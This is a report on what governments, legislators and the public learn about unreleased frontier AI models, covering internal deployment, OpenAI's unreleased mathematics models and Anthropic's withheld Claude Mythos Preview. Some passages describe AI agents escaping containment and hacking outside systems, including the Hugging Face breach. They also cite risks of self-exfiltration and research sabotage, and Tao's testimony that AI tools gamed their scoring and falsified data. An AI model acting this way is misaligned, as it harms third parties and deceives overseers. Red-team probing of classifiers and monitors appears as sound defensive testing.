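# Disclosing AI capabilities before release: what governments, legislators and the public know about unreleased models

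## Unreleased AI models and who knows what they can do

AI companies often keep new models internal for months, and they may never release some of them. A company's staff learn what an unreleased model can do by testing and using it, while everyone else depends mostly on what the company chooses to tell them. This matters most for frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far, because some of their abilities may be new. A model that can find flaws in software or speed up scientific research affects security and public policy whether or not it is released. How much outsiders can find out about a model depends largely on the stage it has reached.

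### From training to public release

To build a frontier model, developers collect and clean data, then start pre-training, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio and gradually forms internal representations of the patterns in them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, staff refine the model on chosen examples and reward it for good answers, running tests as they go. They then connect it to other software, such as filters that block harmful requests or tools for browsing the web. These steps overlap, and companies keep adjusting models that are already in use.

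A company can deploy a model without releasing it to customers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adds that the system must be doing real work, so a tool that engineers have built but not yet put to use is still in development. Development and internal deployment can be hard to separate, because staff who write code with a new model are also finding out how well it performs.

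Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, use a broader definition. They count any model that does sensitive work inside a company, such as AI research or safety testing, even if customers can use it too. The narrower definition leaves out public models, which a company may run in-house with fewer restrictions and more permissions than any customer gets.

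In a restricted release, a company gives a limited set of outside organisations access to a model. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced but withheld from the public. A public release makes a model generally available. Not every model is released publicly. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a provider may use a model internally for its entire lifetime.

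| Stage | Who can observe the model directly | What other people have to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Training and internal testing | Research and engineering staff; outside testers and agencies that have an arrangement with the company | Company statements, leaks |
| Internal deployment | A wider group of staff; a few outside reviewers | Company statements and risk reports; for some regulators, confidential summaries |
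| Restricted release | Chosen partners, and sometimes testers and agencies | The company's announcement and whatever the partners may say |
| Public release | Customers, researchers, journalists, rivals, officials and legislators | Published tests, press coverage, other people's experience |

Outside testers can get access to models before release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do on their own, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before deployment and published summaries in June and September 2026. Some outsiders also see documents and internal systems. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic shared existing internal materials with METR for an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, and answered METR's questions in writing and in conversation. A METR staff member later spent three weeks attacking part of the system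 Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

Such access can change what the public reads. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, later updated its review, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models for national security risks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests frontier models and publishes findings. Anthropic and OpenAI have given both bodies non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Government testers found ways around them, and the companies used the results to strengthen the filters. The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects US national security systems, so an AI result about encryption is relevant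 to both jobs.

Legislators mostly learn about unreleased models secondhand, from briefings, the press and witnesses. Witnesses at a House subcommittee hearing on AI security on June 4, 2026, included a Google vice president and the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

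### Disclosure, access and published methods

Disclosure means telling people outside the company that a capability exists. Access means letting them use the model. Publishing a method means explaining how the company obtained a result, in enough detail that others can learn from it. A company can do one of these without the others, though news coverage often treats them as the same thing.

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solving five of the six problems. A month later the model was still months from release, as AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) noted. OpenAI had disclosed the score without releasing the model or explaining how to build it.

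An accidental leak can give people access to AI models before anyone has described what the models can do. The same month, a staffer at the US government's Department of Government Efficiency leaked access to at least 52 internal language models belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI. Access can also be planned, as when an evaluator tests a model before release, and the evaluator may work with it before the public hears anything about its abilities.

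Meta's engineers published a paper on TestGen-LLM, a tool that writes tests for software, but Meta used the tool only internally, on Instagram and Facebook. Stix and colleagues think the paper was probably the first report of AI-written code in use at industrial scale. Publishing a method also discloses the capability. The reverse isn't true, since most users of commercial models know little about how those models were built.

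A company can disclose an unreleased model's capabilities to a regulator but not the public, or to both at different times. METR's January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* compares this with the handling of newly found software flaws, where responsible disclosure does not require an immediate announcement.

### What outsiders learn from a public release

Once a model is public, its developer no longer controls most of the evidence about it. Customers report strange behaviour, researchers run their own tests, journalists write about both, and competitors look for weaknesses. Kwon and Casper point out that this information reaches regulators regardless of what the company discloses. They contrast this with internal deployment, which produces no such signals, so information comes out only when the company decides to release it.

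Released models also change less often than internal ones. Customers need a product that behaves consistently from week to week, so companies issue distinct versions that testers can examine and compare. Companies have less reason to do this for internal models. Engineers can continuously retrain an internal model on the company's own code, connect it to other systems or split it into several variants, so even an accurate description of it may quickly go out of date.

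Epoch AI, a research group that combines many test results into one index, calculated in 2026 that the best open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. It could do this because both kinds of model were available to test. Outsiders cannot calculate the internal-public gap, the difference in capability between the best model inside a company and the best one the public can use, unless the company supplies the figure for its internal model.

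Knowledge of that gap is therefore patchy. Stix and colleagues looked for public evidence in 2025 and found only a handful of cases. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released it. OpenAI had its speech model Voice Engine for over a year before the public did, and used the time partly for safety research.

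AI Frontiers expects the gap to widen as models become able to do the work of engineers and researchers, because a company gains by keeping such models from its rivals. Stix and colleagues make a similar prediction for companies that believe the first to build human-level AI will take most of the market. Both predictions rest on companies' incentives, but companies also have incentives to release models. They earn money from the models they sell, and in 2025 they were releasing new ones at a competitive pace.

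Developers, too, learn more about a model after its release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from tests before deployment do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. Stix and colleagues likewise expect companies to discover many abilities and faults through use. So even a company that disclosed everything it knew about an unreleased model would omit abilities and faults it had not yet discovered.

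Outsiders occasionally see evidence of internal models, usually when something goes wrong. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model had powered the agent. OpenAI then said that the agent had run on a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Kwon and Casper's statement that internal systems generate no external signals is therefore a little too strong. Their broader point still holds, because Hugging Face learned which models were involved from OpenAI, even though it had those records to study.

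### Risks before release

With most products the main danger is to the buyer, so it makes sense to test them before sale, as with crash tests for cars and choking-hazard checks for toys. METR argued in a 2025 essay that powerful AI is different because a company can endanger the public merely by possessing a model or using it internally.

Theft is the simplest risk from an unreleased model. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and someone who copies them can run the model without the developer's controls. A company can stop using a model or close off public access, but METR notes that training is harder to reverse because someone may steal the weights as long as they exist. A rival state that wanted to reach the frontier rather than follow it would need to steal an internal model soon after training. The known breaches did not go that far. In a serious breach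 in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models, but not the models themselves.

Employees may also misuse a model for their own purposes. They can often do more with it than customers can, because companies keep "helpful-only" versions for research, which comply with any request, including harmful ones. Staff with the right permissions can also rewrite an internal system's instructions or connect it to other tools.

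A model can cause harm without any human intending it. METR is concerned that an AI agent might pursue goals nobody gave it, sabotage research or copy its own weights to outside computers, and that this could begin during training. The damage it could do depends on its permissions. Stix and colleagues distinguish between systems that can read a company's code and research, those that can write new code, and those that can put changes into effect without a person's approval. They acknowledged in 2025 that no public evidence showed which permissions internal systems had.

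There is now more evidence that AI models can cause harm before release, though it comes from tests rather than everyday internal work. The OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped controlled environments during security tests and hacked outside companies' systems.

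Companies use their current models to build the next ones. Kwon and Casper call internal deployment "upstream" of external deployment because what a company does with its internal models affects which products appear later, and how soon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude" and that AI generates about 90% of the company's internal code. OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex releases. Anthropic's staff reported an average fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview, which they used widely in the later stages of its development, before outsiders had it.

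These are the companies' own figures, and we can't tell from the share of code that AI writes who chose the direction of the research. But the practice already exists. Charnock and colleagues warn that a faulty or compromised model could corrupt the training data of its successor, so a problem that began in a model that was never released might end up in one the public can use.

### Three steps of political awareness

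People can benefit from knowing about a capability even if they never use the model. METR gives the example of image generators with their safeguards removed, which can produce photorealistic pictures of almost any scene. Someone who has heard of this can treat a suspicious photograph with caution and is harder to fool.

Political awareness of an AI capability works similarly, in three steps: knowing that the capability exists, understanding what it implies, and acting on it. For a legislator faced with the image generator, knowing means having heard what it can produce, and understanding means seeing how it could affect elections or evidence in court. Acting might mean holding a hearing, drafting a bill or deciding that existing law is good enough. Voters can act too, by changing how they vote or what they ask of their representatives.

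Announcements, briefings and polls can show who knew of a capability and when. It is harder to establish from outside whether they understood it, and often the best available sign is the quality of the questions officials ask. Official actions such as letters, orders and votes are public or usually become public.

Knowing, understanding and acting do not always happen in that order. After the Hugging Face attack, Senator Josh Hawley acted to find out more by sending OpenAI 16 questions about what had happened, in connection with a planned Senate subcommittee investigation, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Kwon and Casper use the term "domain awareness" for the knowledge that sound policy requires. The term covers knowing and much of understanding, but not the decision to act.

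Government inaction is weak evidence that officials don't know about an unreleased model or what it can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, they may adopt measures that are ineffective or harmful, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people unprotected. An official who knows about an unreleased model and understands it reasonably well may still decide to wait.

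## GPT-4, o1 and the 2026 mathematics results: capabilities known first inside companies

OpenAI had two of the longest known delays between a company having a capability and outsiders learning of it. It released GPT-4 about seven months after pre-training ended and kept o1 secret for ten months, according to Buck's post *How useful is the information you get* on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI's o1 was an early reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before answering.

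### Seven months for GPT-4, ten for o1

OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 around August 2022 and released it seven months later, in March 2023. In November 2022, the company launched ChatGPT, which ran on the older GPT-3.5. Many people therefore formed their first impression of chatbots from GPT-3.5, and outsiders did not know that a much more capable successor already existed. According to Buck, ChatGPT seems to have surprised everyone, including the people who had worked on it. Still, OpenAI could not have released GPT-4 in August 2022, because it needed some of the seven months for post-training and testing.

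OpenAI already had a project called Q* in November 2023, ten months before it released o1 in September 2024. Press reports had mentioned Q*, but outsiders had no model to test, so they judged AI capabilities by the models they could use. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that in 2024 a model could barely solve any problems in a high school mathematics competition.

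OpenAI had been using reinforcement learning to improve a model's written reasoning, rewarding the model when its reasoning led to a correct answer. Buck heard that the company wrongly assumed its rivals also knew about the method. If so, staff at other leading companies may have been nearly as uninformed as the public. The method stayed secret for those ten months, but OpenAI may have finished o1 itself much later than November 2023.

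Buck argues that competition has since shortened such delays, because OpenAI's lead has shrunk and the company probably can't hold back a leading model for seven months. Buck guesses that an employee's private information is now worth about as much as seeing semi-public information, including rumours, 2.5 months early. Company staff Buck asked gave similar answers, but Buck is not very sure of the figure and would like to see a proper survey. In a recent case that fits the argument, Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos Preview about a month after deploying it internally.

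The evidence from 2026 supports Buck more on announcements than on models. Companies published striking results soon after getting them, partly because their rivals were close behind. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a major result in complexity theory. But the models behind such announcements often stayed internal. That month, OpenAI published a chart of its base models that included an internal model better at predicting text than GPT-6.2 Astra, which it had just released. The chart does not show how long OpenAI had had the internal model.

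Buck also expects the trend to reverse if one company's AI speeds up its research enough to give it a secure lead, since the company would then be under less pressure to release. AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic. Patel reports that METR found the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI. Anthropic says Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. There is less evidence of a secure lead, since two companies could prove the same theorem on the same day.

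### What a delay hides

The faster models improve, the more outsiders miss when disclosure is delayed. A METR study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), tracks the "time horizon" of AI models. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. On METR's tasks, which are largely software work, the time horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

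Suppose the best public model has a time horizon of H hours, and a company has just finished a model that it will release in d months. If the trend continues, the best public model d months from now will have a horizon of H × 2^(d/3.6) hours. If the new model is on trend when it is released, it must already have that horizon, which puts the company's staff ahead of the public by a factor of 2^(d/3.6).

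| Delay before release | Factor hidden | Horizon inside the company if the best public model reaches 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1.3 | 35 hours |
| 2.5 months | 1.6 | 44 hours |
| 3.5 months | 2.0 | 53 hours |
| 7 months | 3.8 | 104 hours |
| 10 months | 6.9 | 185 hours |

The 27 hours in the last column is the longest horizon METR reported for public models in November 2026, on its newest and hardest checkable tasks.

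The calculation assumes that unreleased models follow the trend METR measured on public ones, which they may not. It also assumes that the model is complete on the first day of the delay. Counting from the end of pre-training, as with GPT-4, therefore overstates the gap, because post-training adds abilities. A rival may also release an equally good model during the delay, and outsiders would then see the capability sooner than the first company intended.

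How much a delay hides depends heavily on the doubling time. The doubling time of 3.6 months describes recent progress, so the last two rows show what delays as long as GPT-4's and o1's would hide now, not what they hid then. With a doubling time of seven months, a ten-month delay would hide only a 2.7-fold increase. If the doubling time fell to two months, a delay of three and a half months would hide a 3.4-fold increase.

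A longer time horizon also doesn't mean equal improvement at everything. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An internal model with seven times the horizon of a public one might be only slightly better at choosing a research direction.

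### Mathematics from models nobody outside could use

In July 2025 OpenAI's experimental model solved olympiad problems that already had known solutions. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had posed in 1946 and mathematicians had not settled.

The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős showed that a suitable grid produces slightly more than n such pairs. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for every positive number δ, the maximum stays below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough. Disproving this requires finding a fixed positive δ such that, for arbitrarily large n, some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1+δ) of these pairs.

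The model reached the result by combining discrete geometry with algebraic number theory, a distant field. 南 (2026) reports in *OpenAI模型推翻80年的数学经典猜想，引发学界震动* that even an abridged version of its reasoning ran to more than 75,000 words. The mathematician Timothy Gowers said he would have recommended acceptance without hesitation if a human had submitted the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*. Hulick (2026) reports in *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails* that the result is correct but challenges the way mathematicians check proofs, credit ideas and keep research open to everyone.

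In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) stated that the company had found the May disproof "while evaluating an unreleased model", and added ten more results. Самойлова (2026) reported in *Внутренняя модель OpenAI получила 372 новых решения математических задач* that an internal OpenAI model had produced 372 new solutions to mathematical problems by October. One proved that five colours are not enough to paint the plane so that points one unit apart always differ in colour.

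OpenAI also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. According to Patel, the AI took 88 hours. In November Levent Alpoge, an Anthropic employee, announced a proof of another Millennium Prize problem, the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Claude. Giella (2026) reported in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* that Alpoge described guiding the AI through the proof until "Claude began to leave me in awe". Later that month Anthropic published results on encryption from an internal Claude model. On December 4 OpenAI released six papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology.

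A proof is unusually good evidence about an unreleased model, because mathematicians can check it without using the model or trusting the company's test scores. Many of the recent proofs are also in a form that a computer can verify. An outsider who reads a correct proof of a famous conjecture learns that the model can do at least this much, with whatever help it had, though it may be able to do a good deal more.

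The model's reliability is much harder to infer. Readers cannot calculate a success rate from a list of 372 solutions unless the company also discloses how many problems the model tried. Companies choose which successes to publish, and Patel thinks they use the results to "hype up future model releases". The human contribution can also be unclear. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, stressed that human researchers had taken part in the unit distance work.

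The cost is also unclear. A solving time of 88 hours could mean one copy of a model working alone, or thousands working in parallel at great expense. This matters for policy because cost affects whether a capability spreads to many users or stays with the few organisations that can pay for it.

Proofs also reveal little about dangerous skills. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Testimony of Dr. Terence Tao*, told a House subcommittee that AI excels at tasks where someone can quickly check the answer, but may take dangerous shortcuts elsewhere. He said AI tools had gamed the measures used to score them and falsified data to reach their goals. A mathematician checking a proof has no reason to look for such behaviour, and the proof's validity does not depend on whether the model also knows how to attack a power grid.

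### OpenAI's record of its pre-training

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI released *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which made public the company's internal measurements of how well its base models predict text. A base model is one that has been pre-trained but not yet post-trained. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that competitors would see more clearly from the figures where OpenAI stood, but he considered shared safety measures more urgent.

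The measure is called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token (a word or piece of a word). The evaluator takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability, does the same for every token in a test set, and averages the results. A lower score is better. A log-perplexity of 0.99 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens is about 37%, and 0.70 means it is about 50%.

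*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports perplexity scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers watched the answers arrive in their workplace chat, including solutions to problems they had thought about for years. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, including some that nobody yet has a test for.

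Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the 13 models for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. They excluded the internal model from this calculation, so the acceleration is visible in OpenAI's other models alone.

The record helps settle whether pre-training was still improving, which outsiders had been arguing about without data. Raschka said in 2025 that it was, and takes the figures as confirmation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite being almost three years apart. People who saw a plateau in OpenAI's pre-training were therefore close to right until the end of 2025, but were wrong soon afterward. Without the internal figures,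 they would have had trouble telling improvements in pre-training from improvements in post-training.

Outsiders can draw only limited conclusions from the record. Log-perplexity doesn't capture post-training, which accounted for most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025. The test set is small and comes from OpenAI's own code, and companies divide text into tokens differently, so scores are hard to compare across companies. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, according to Mowshowitz, who doubts it. Raschka would like to see the scores plotted against the computing power used in training, which would show whether the gains came from better methods or just more chips.

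Pachocki links scores below 0.8 with major new abilities in cybersecurity as well as mathematics. An outsider who knew that an internal model scored below 0.8 could therefore suspect it is good at hacking, but would need separate tests to find out how good.

Companies do not usually release this much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. The evaluators were free to publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Readers therefore had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

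### Who changed their mind

Published results can change an outsider's expectations even when the model behind them is unavailable. Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On November 13, he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

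The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason. Patel argues that AI research suits current models even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want new concepts and understanding, which settling many conjectures only partly provides. AI companies mostly want to know whether a new training recipe works, which they can test. A model that persistently tries many ideas and combines methods from different fields could therefore be very useful to them, even if it never produces a profound question.

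This argument assumes that experiments in AI research can be judged as quickly and clearly as proofs, which may not be true. Choosing which experiments to run also takes judgment, and METR found models weaker at that. Other close observers expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives a chance of about 20% that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

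The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes a similar shift in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*. He writes that twenty years ago even sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic would be when AI solved Millennium Prize problems. By September 2026 he thought that time had come. Patel and Aaronson both follow the field closely, so their reactions are a poor guide to how less specialised readers reacted to the same news.

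There is little evidence that officials drew similar conclusions from the mathematics. Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action on AI in September, but *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) traces the alarm to Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, and to current staff who agreed with Coxon that AI could cause human extinction. None of the lawmakers quoted in the article mentions a mathematical result.

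Members of the House subcommittee on research and technology heard about the results on December 1, when Tao testified that AI agents had solved many long-standing problems, often with little expertise from the people running them. The testimony doesn't show whether any members revised their expectations as Patel had. Tao called for strenuous testing of new models and asked Congress to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, its former scientific advisory agency, so that lawmakers could get independent advice on AI.

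## Claude Mythos Preview: a model announced but withheld from the public

Mathematicians could check OpenAI's proofs without using the model that wrote them. Claims about hacking ability are harder to check, because the best evidence is a list of unfixed flaws in widely used software, and publishing it would help attackers. Anthropic faced this problem in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws and writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of them.

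### From internal use to the announcement

Early signs during training suggested that the model would be powerful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its published report on the model's abilities, tests and risks, describes how staff, for the first time, spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behaviour before using it widely, to gain some assurance that it would not damage the company's own systems. Anthropic then made an early version available for internal use on February 24, 2026.

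Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 42 days later, but the news had already leaked. On March 26, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had left a draft announcement in an unsecured, searchable data store, along with close to 3,000 other unpublished files. The draft named the model, described it as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities and outlined a plan to give defenders early access. Anthropic blamed human error and confirmed that a small group of customers was testing the model.

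For 12 days, the public knew that the model existed, what worried the company most, and roughly what the company planned to do. The April announcement added test results, examples of flaws that software makers had since fixed, and the names of partners.

On April 10 Fortune (2026), citing Axios, reported that Anthropic had warned US officials about the model at least a month earlier, which puts the first warnings about two weeks before the leak. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on March 29 that Anthropic was privately telling top officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Many partner companies had also been using the model for several weeks by April 7, and the known dates don't show whether officials or partners learned of it first.

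Some politicians questioned AI companies before the announcement. On April 2, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wrote to Anthropic about a leak of its source code. Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026) reported that the letter also raised concern that hackers would use the upcoming Mythos model. At about the same time, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet, Microsoft and two security companies about the security of AI models, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026).

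Shortly before announcing Mythos, Anthropic met the operators of Australia's critical infrastructure and gave them a general warning about AI-powered cyberattacks. It did not tell them the model was coming, according to Capital Brief's *Anthropic briefed critical infrastructure providers on AI threat — but didn’t discuss Mythos*.

### What each group received

Anthropic gave partners access to the model itself through Project Glasswing, a programme it announced with 11 outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity work, mainly finding and fixing flaws in their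 own systems and in open-source code.

Federal agencies had different levels of access to the model. Anthropic briefed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian infrastructure, and CAISI. A company official told Defense One (2026) that "bringing government into the loop early" had been a priority from the start. But two weeks after the announcement, CISA could not use the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The NSA was using it and CAISI was reportedly testing it, while the Treasury was negotiating for access.

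The NSA had the model even though the Defense Department, which the NSA is part of, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". CISA had only a description of the model, although banks and power companies look to CISA for advice on which threats to deal with first. Axios could not establish why CISA lacked access. The agency had lost more than a third of its workforce, but that may be unrelated.

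On April 7, the day of the announcement, Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of the largest banks to the Treasury at short notice. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) lists the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those called. The officials wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was about financial stability and unrelated to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

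JPMorganChase was the only bank among the partners Anthropic named, and its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, could not attend the meeting. The meeting was not reported for a few days, so bank customers who read about the model on April 7 could not learn from the news that the government considered it urgent enough to call in the heads of their banks.

The public got a system card of more than 240 pages, the first Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling generally. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-behaved model so far, but wrote that its rare bad actions could be "very concerning" because it was so capable. The company also warned that its current methods might not prevent catastrophic behaviour in much more advanced systems. Readers learned a good deal about the model, but almost all of the information came from Anthropic.

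### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic's reasoning depends on how software gets repaired. Someone finds a flaw and reports it to the program's maintainers, who confirm it, write a patch and publish an update. Attackers can still exploit the flaw until users install the update. By convention, researchers keep the details private for 90 days after finding a flaw, or for about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes first.

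A model like Mythos Preview makes finding and exploiting software flaws much quicker, but people still do much of the checking and patching, which is slower. If attackers and defenders got the model on the same day, attackers could exploit newly found flaws before defenders had fixed them. Giving it to defenders first lets them start checking and patching early.

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, expected other companies to release comparable models within six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI was already finalising a similar model, also for a limited group. Graham said one reason for speaking publicly was that the security industry needed to know such models were coming. Anthropic hoped to offer models of this class to the public once it had filters that could block dangerous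 uses, and planned to try the filters on a weaker model first.

It is less clear how much of the decision was Anthropic's own. According to the system card, the company's safety policy did not require it to withhold the model. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said on Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the release "until our officials have figured everything out". Both accounts can be true, since a company can choose to wait and also promise officials that it will. But the public had no document showing what Anthropic had agreed to.

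Anthropic may also have given up less by withholding the model than it seems. Graham said the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available, and the leaked draft described the model as expensive to run and not ready for general release. Safety was still the main reason Anthropic gave in public, and nothing in the leaked draft contradicts it.

Some security experts and open-source developers wanted a general release, so that every defender could use the model. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that, whichever choice was right, the decision had rested with "a handful of private actors who aren't accountable to the public".

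### What Project Glasswing found

On May 22 Anthropic published its first results in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). About 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of that severity. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's best public model.

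Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. The company gave enough detail about these to follow what happened next.

| Step | Flaws the model rated high or critical, or that reviewers confirmed as such |
|---|---|
| Reported by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by outside security firms or, in a few cases, Anthropic | 1,752 |
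| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Disclosed to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The last two rows include some flaws that Anthropic passed on without checking because the maintainers had asked for them directly. The severity of those flaws is the model's own estimate.

About nine in ten of the checked flaws were real, but the model overrated their seriousness. Reviewers confirmed only 62% as high or critical. Anthropic multiplied that rate by the 6,202 reports to estimate that the scan had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. The estimate holds only if the unchecked reports resemble the checked ones. If reviewers began with the most convincing reports, the true figure would be lower.

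These results partly answer an early criticism. In April Anthropic announced "thousands" of serious vulnerabilities. *Anthropic's claims for Claude Mythos raise questions* recounts how the technology site *Tom's Hardware* pointed out that people had reviewed only 198 cases. By late May outside firms had checked almost nine times as many. They had still confirmed just over 1,000 vulnerabilities in open-source code, so "thousands" depended either on Anthropic's estimate or on the partners' own counts, which outsiders could not inspect.

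The counts also don't show how many attacks the programme prevented, because attackers might never have found many of these flaws, and some may be hard to exploit in practice. They don't show what an older model would have found with the same money and staff either, which matters a great deal for judging how new the capability was.

The head start was being lost at the patching stage. Maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws disclosed to them. Anthropic said that the 90-day window had barely begun and that its count probably missed some unannounced fixes. But it acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked it to slow down. In June the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) counted 1,596 vulnerabilities disclosed to maintainers and 97 fixed.

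Other AI tools besides Mythos also contributed to the surge in reports. Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program installed on billions of devices. He wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that security researchers using various AI tools were sending the project more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025, and that he was spending almost every working day on them. A head start helps volunteers less when they already have more reports than they can handle.

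### Was the warning marketing?

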